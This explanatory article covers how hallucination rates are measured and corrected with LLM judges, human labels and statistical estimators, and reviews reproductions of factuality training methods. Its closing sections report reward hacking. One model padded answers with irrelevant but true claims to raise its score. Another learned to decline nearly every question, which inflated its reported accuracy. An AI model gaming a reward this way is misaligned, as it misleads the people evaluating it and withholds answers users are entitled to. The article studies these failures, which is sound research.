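A judge may give its own answers high scores because it is biased or because those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested 11 models and found that those best at solving tasks were generally also the most accurate judges. To separate these causes, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference scores for the same answers, and counts only the difference as bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies judges that score only answers from related models, not their own. It also records the probability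 each judge assigns to the text, because earlier research linked self-preference to familiar wording.

The medical and customer service studies measured overall quality, which is more a matter of taste than whether a source supports a claim. There is less evidence on hallucination labels, and it is less worrying. When Tamber and colleagues used three models as judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, behind o3-mini, while the other two judges ranked Gemini first.

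The 900 answers from Valjakka and colleagues allow another rough check, because two of the judges had also written some of the answers. These are the shares of false answers that each judge passed with the factual prompt:

| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | 51% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 33% | 40% |

Both judges were most lenient towards Mistral, but each accepted a larger share of its own false answers than of the other judge's false answers. This could be mild self-preference, or a model that gets a fact wrong when answering may also be likely to get it wrong when judging. The table covers only two small judges and does not control for how hard the errors were to spot, so it is not enough to separate the two explanations. Using a judge from a different company is an easy precaution, but that judge could still share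 the answering model's mistakes.

### Expert subjects

Specialised subjects are hard for both automatic annotators and people, as the clinicians' disagreements over medical answers showed. FactReview's results vary by field. It labelled as supported 4.4% of the flawed or questionable claims in accepted papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference, and 9.5% of those in papers from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences. Two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, also did worse on the journal's papers. The test included only 26 of these papers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

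Even people who have published research in a field can be poor at annotating long reports about it. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check research reports that AI models had written in answer to the specialists' own questions. Each specialist had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the field, and had to pass hidden tests to be paid in full. A quarter of the claims they checked had known labels. Most of these were real sentences into which the researchers had inserted an error, such as a wrong citation or an overgeneralisation.

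The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four-fifths of these claims contained a planted error, so anyone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. The specialists must have accepted many of the errors. The researchers note that checking a single claim can take hours, and each report contributed 40 claims.

The specialists did much better when they reviewed evidence that a model had gathered. In this second stage, whenever a model disagreed with the current label, it had to submit its evidence, and a specialist decided whether to change the label. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. Some of this gain may have come from the specialists looking at the claims again.

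Yue and colleagues found a similar benefit when students reviewed papers with help from FactReview. Students found an average of 5.6 known problems per paper in 96 minutes when working alone, and 9.4 in 25 minutes with FactReview's report. The list of known problems favoured FactReview, because annotators had built it by correcting claims that FactReview's software extracted. But the adjudicators who matched the students' findings to the list didn't know who had received help.

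DeepFact also introduces an automatic checker that reads full documents and generates follow-up questions about them. On the DeepFact benchmark, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, which relies on search snippets. Checkers of this kind had proposed some of the corrections to the benchmark's labels, so the comparison may favour the new checker. Even so, SAFE's design suits simple facts about people and places, and its results on biographies are a poor guide to how well it would check a research report.

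## What labelling errors do to reported rates and to trained models

A published hallucination rate is usually the share of claims that an automatic annotator flagged. That share includes the annotator's false alarms and leaves out the unsupported claims it missed. These errors partly cancel, but how much they cancel depends on how many claims are really unsupported.

### Correcting a measured rate

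Write $\theta$ for the true share of unsupported claims, $r$ for the measured share, $f_s$ for the false support rate and $f_a$ for the false alarm rate. The annotator flags the unsupported claims it catches plus the supported claims it wrongly rejects:

$$r=\theta(1-f_s)+(1-\theta)f_a$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta=\frac{r-f_a}{1-f_s-f_a}$$

The annotator in the earlier 100-claim example had a false support rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It flagged 22% of the claims, which corrects to (0.22 − 0.10)/0.60, or 20%. The raw figure was nearly right only because its 8 false alarms almost balanced its 6 misses. Here is what the same annotator would report for other models:

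| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 73% |
| 20% | 22% | 36% |
| 25% | 25% | 30% |
| 40% | 34% | 18% |
| 60% | 46% | 9% |

The reported rate of unsupported content is more than twice the true rate for the most accurate model, and below the true rate for the least accurate. Differences between models also shrink to 60% of their true size, so a 15-point gap between the first two rows becomes 9 points.

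Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

The correction matters even for a judge that is usually right. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5 mini with human labels on 1,853 answers to questions about common misconceptions. GPT-5 mini agreed with 95.3% of the labels, missed 0.46% of the wrong answers and rejected 8.5% of the correct ones. If a model gave wrong answers 5% of the time, a judge with these error rates would flag 13% of its answers as wrong, and about 62% of those flags would be false.

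The error rates are themselves estimates from human-labelled claims, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people have labelled $n_u$ unsupported and $n_s$ supported claims, and the annotator alone has labelled $n$ others. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{(1-f_s-f_a)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\theta^2\frac{f_s(1-f_s)}{n_u}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{f_a(1-f_a)}{n_s}\right]$$

With only the example's 20 unsupported and 80 supported claims, the corrected rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points, no matter how many claims the annotator labels. For the model with a true rate of 5%, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 15.5%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, so labelling more supported claims would reduce it most. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten examples of each kind and then choosing which kind to add.

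### When error rates do not carry over

The correction works for a new model only if the annotator's two error rates are the same on that model's answers as before. It still works if the share of unsupported claims changes.

A labeller's error rates often change with the model whose answers it checks. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5-mini used the same prompt to check answers from three models for factual correctness. It rejected 6.5% of Gemma's correct answers but 21.1% of Mistral's. Overall, it flagged 53% of Mistral's answers, while humans flagged 51%. Correcting the 53% with the error rates measured on Gemma's answers would give 62%, much further from the humans' 51% than the uncorrected figure.

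Labelling errors can do more damage when the aim is to compare two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw labels from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

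The formula's denominator, $1-f_s-f_a$, explains why. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

A shared correction can also distort a comparison when the judge's error rates for the two models are similar. In mathematics, the two models were almost tied, and Fiedler found no significant difference in how well the judge graded them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing a judge-based rate state whether it is raw or corrected, and give the judge's error rates for each model with confidence intervals.

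### Combining automatic and human labels

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another approach, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It uses a small random sample of the model's own claims, labelled by people, to measure how far the annotator's rate is off. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the simplest version as

$$\hat\theta=r-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\hat y_j-y_j)$$

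Here $k$ is the number of claims that people labelled, $\hat y_j$ is 1 if the annotator flagged claim $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if people found it unsupported.

Suppose the annotator flags 22% of 12,000 claims as unsupported. People label another 600 claims from the same pool and find 123 (20.5%) unsupported. The annotator flags 138 of these 600 (23%), so it overcounts by 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 22% gives a corrected rate of 19.5%.

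The estimate has no systematic error, because the annotator's mistakes in a random sample are on average the same as in the rest of the pool. It does not rely on error rates from another model, but it requires a new human-labelled sample for each model.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and adds only part of the automatic information:

$$\hat\theta=\bar y+\lambda(r-r_k)$$

where $\bar y$ is the share that people found unsupported, $r_k$ is the share of the same claims that the annotator flagged, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to minimise the variance. For the example annotator, the best weight is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 20.0%.

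The variance formulas from Chen and colleagues show how much each method gains. These are the 95% margins of error for the example, if the true rate is 20% and the claims are independent:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 600 human labels alone | 3.2 points |
| Correction formula, using the 600 to estimate the error rates | 4.7 points |
| Simplest prediction-powered estimate | 3.1 points |
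| PPI++ | 2.6 points |

The correction formula gives a worse estimate than the human labels alone. Even with PPI++, 12,000 automatic labels add only as much precision as about 280 more human labels. They are still worth using, because they would cost a few hundred dollars at most, while checking 280 claims by hand would cost about $2,100 at $7.50 each. A better annotator would help far more. If its false support rate were 10% and its false alarm rate 2%, the margin of error would be 1.6 points, which would otherwise take about 2,400 human labels.

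The correction formula still has one advantage over prediction-powered estimates, which is that it stays valid when the human-labelled examples contain a different share of unsupported content from the answers being measured, as long as the labeller's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates become biased in this case, which would arise with a test set built to be half unsupported.

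Another option is to discard automatic labels that are probably wrong. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a classifier to predict when a judge will agree with people, and keeps only the labels for which it predicts agreement. It tests this on people's preferences between answers, which GPT-5.2 matched 68% of the time.

### Claims from one answer are not independent

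All of these margins treat claims as independent, but errors cluster within answers, as noted earlier. The annotator's mistakes cluster too, because one outdated web page can lead to wrong labels for several claims. Some claims are also near-duplicates. Amatya and colleagues report that VeriScore counted the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was "a community leader" twice, the second time with "an" instead of "a".

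With the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, 600 human-labelled claims from 50 answers carry about as much information as 190 independent ones. The margin of error for human labels alone grows from 3.2 to 5.7 points.

A bootstrap over whole answers accounts for this. A program draws 50 answers at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and calculates the rate across all their claims. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the resulting rates form the interval.

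The unit to draw depends on the study's design. Valjakka and colleagues draw whole questions, because three models answered each question and a hard question affects all three. When errors carry over within a conversation, the unit should be the conversation. Amatya and colleagues avoided most of the problem in their human audit of VeriScore by taking at most one claim from each answer.

### Detector rankings change with the test labels

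Labelling errors also affect research on hallucination detectors such as semantic entropy. Researchers rate a detector by how well its scores predict a set of labels, and those labels often come from another automatic method.

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested six detectors on short answers with two kinds of label. The first came from ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and is a common choice in this research. Answers with a score below 0.3 counted as hallucinated. The second came from GPT-4o-mini as a judge. These are the AUROC values for Mistral 7B's answers to questions from Google searches:

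| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (internal activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (internal activations) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (word probabilities) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet (internal activations) | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, and perplexity falls from third to fifth. The paper reports perplexity's drop in score as 45.9%, which is relative to the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score of 0.852.

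Answer length explains much of the change. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the ROUGE threshold, even when correct. For this model, eRank and Eigenscore scores also correlated strongly with length (0.80 and 0.89). A detector that mostly measures length will therefore score very well against labels that also mostly measure length. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in the answers, AUROC against ROUGE labels rose from 0.85 to as much as 0.96.

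On 200 answers labelled by three people, 74% of the judge's hallucination labels were right, compared with 40% of ROUGE's. The comparison probably exaggerates how poorly ROUGE performs in ordinary use, because the sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed.

The choice of label can also change conclusions about the models. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of hallucination metric, using 37 language models. In one set of dialogues, hallucination scores from GPT-4 differed significantly with model size, but scores from Critic, an entailment model trained on dialogue, did not. Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them poor scores for similarity to a reference text and good scores from GPT-4 and Critic.

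Two metrics matched many of the human labels on two datasets only because most of the replies were hallucinated and the metrics labelled every reply as hallucinated. Critic performed well on dialogues like those in its training data but did no better than guessing on HaluEval. GPT-4 was the most consistent, although its agreement with people also varied between datasets.

### Five training methods on one benchmark

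Developers also use automatic labels to train models, by rewarding answers that the annotator rates as well supported. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods:

- **FLAME** ranks answers by their share of supported claims and trains the model to prefer the better ones.
- **FactAlign** uses SAFE to mark whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable.
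- **KnowRL** rewards correct short answers, gives a smaller reward for declining to answer, and checks facts in the model's reasoning.
- **FactGRPO** rewards long answers with a high share of claims that VeriScore labels as supported.
- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows the answer and adjusts the reward accordingly.

None of the published results reproduced in full. FLAME's improvement in biographies reproduced, but the finding that it is no less helpful than standard training did not. It won 37.7% of comparisons instead of the published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points above its starting model, but a version retrained without some of the original data scored 2.6 points below the starting model.

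The researchers then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the results on the same questions. The F1 columns leave out claims that a language model judged irrelevant, and a dagger marks a significant difference from the untrained model in the first three columns:

| Model | Biographies: precision | Biographies: F1 at 20 | General questions: F1 at 19 | TruthfulQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
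| Untrained | 0.351 | 0.325 | 0.500 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 0.338 | 0.324 | 0.492 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 0.343 | 0.326 | 0.478 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 0.281† | 0.291† | 0.500 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 0.342 | 0.342† | 0.489 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.374 | 0.036† | 0.012† | 17.0% |

No method brought a general improvement, and the only two significant gains were on biographies. FactGRPO raised the filtered F1 by 0.017, but this gain was no longer significant when the expected number of claims rose from 20 to 23. FAITH raised the filtered precision, but only because it answered in a few words. Methods that learned from answers collected beforehand did about as well as those that generated new ones during training.

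The common test is weak evidence that these methods can never work. The researchers trained each model once, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and often used less training than the original papers. For example, they trained FactGRPO for about a tenth of its published number of steps. They also note that real gains might not show up in these metrics.

### The scoring varied more than the methods

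Small gains are hard to see with a measure as unstable as VeriScore. When Amatya and colleagues used it to score the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

Changing the evidence had a larger effect. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results cut precision by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length. The untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results supported. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from just below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant.

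The relevance filter described earlier lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. On the short questions, switching to a different judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels. The four models that wrote long answers were all within 7 points of the untrained model in precision.

The audit suggests that the scores are also too low. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The untrained model's biographies averaged 27.6 claims, and VeriScore accepted 12.0 of them, or 43%. If the audit's figures applied to all of these claims, about 17 would be supported, or 62%. This estimate is rough because the audit leaves out the claims on which the two researchers disagreed, which are probably the hardest.

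### How training learned to please the annotator

Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that the annotator scores wrongly or that the reward fails to measure. FactGRPO's reward shows how this can happen. Its main term is

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $S$ is the number supported. The Curie answer, with five supported claims out of seven, would earn 5/8, or 0.63. Correcting the death year would raise this to 0.75. Leaving the mistake in and adding ten true remarks about Nobel Prizes in general would raise it to 15/18, or 0.83.

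Adding a claim raises the expected reward whenever the claim's chance of passing the check is greater than the current $S/(1+T)$. Claims of general knowledge are almost certain to pass. The reward also includes a relevance term, but it adds at most 0.1.

In one run, a model trained without the relevance term said it had no information about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the main term, while a plain admission of ignorance would have scored 0. Restoring the relevance term made no measurable difference to the test results.

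The reward clearly gives credit for supported but irrelevant claims, but the study doesn't show that training made them more common. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such claims, and the figures for the other models that wrote at length were similar or higher, up to 46%.

KnowRL's reward can encourage a model to stop answering. A correct answer scores 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and declining scores 1. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $3p-1$ on average, so declining scores higher whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. In four runs that used the released settings or skipped a preparatory training stage, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of the time. With the full recipe, it declined only 0.2% of the time during training.

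Even so, KnowRL's released model declined to answer 93% of 500 difficult questions, up from 10% before training. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the score excluded questions the model declined. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

FAITH's very short answers have a different cause. Its training starts with examples that contain only brief answers, and this stage alone cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. The later reward, which also came from short questions, did not lengthen the answers.

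Detectors also reproduce their annotator's mistakes. A detector trained on GPT-5 mini's labels might learn to flag cautious wording, because the correct answers that GPT-5 mini rejected in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* were typically hedged or incomplete.

One way to look for these problems is to score a trained model with a reward it was not trained on. Amatya and colleagues scored the long-answer models with all five rewards and got conflicting results. FactGRPO's reward gave FactGRPO's answers the highest scores, but only because all the other models failed its formatting check. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than FLAME's.
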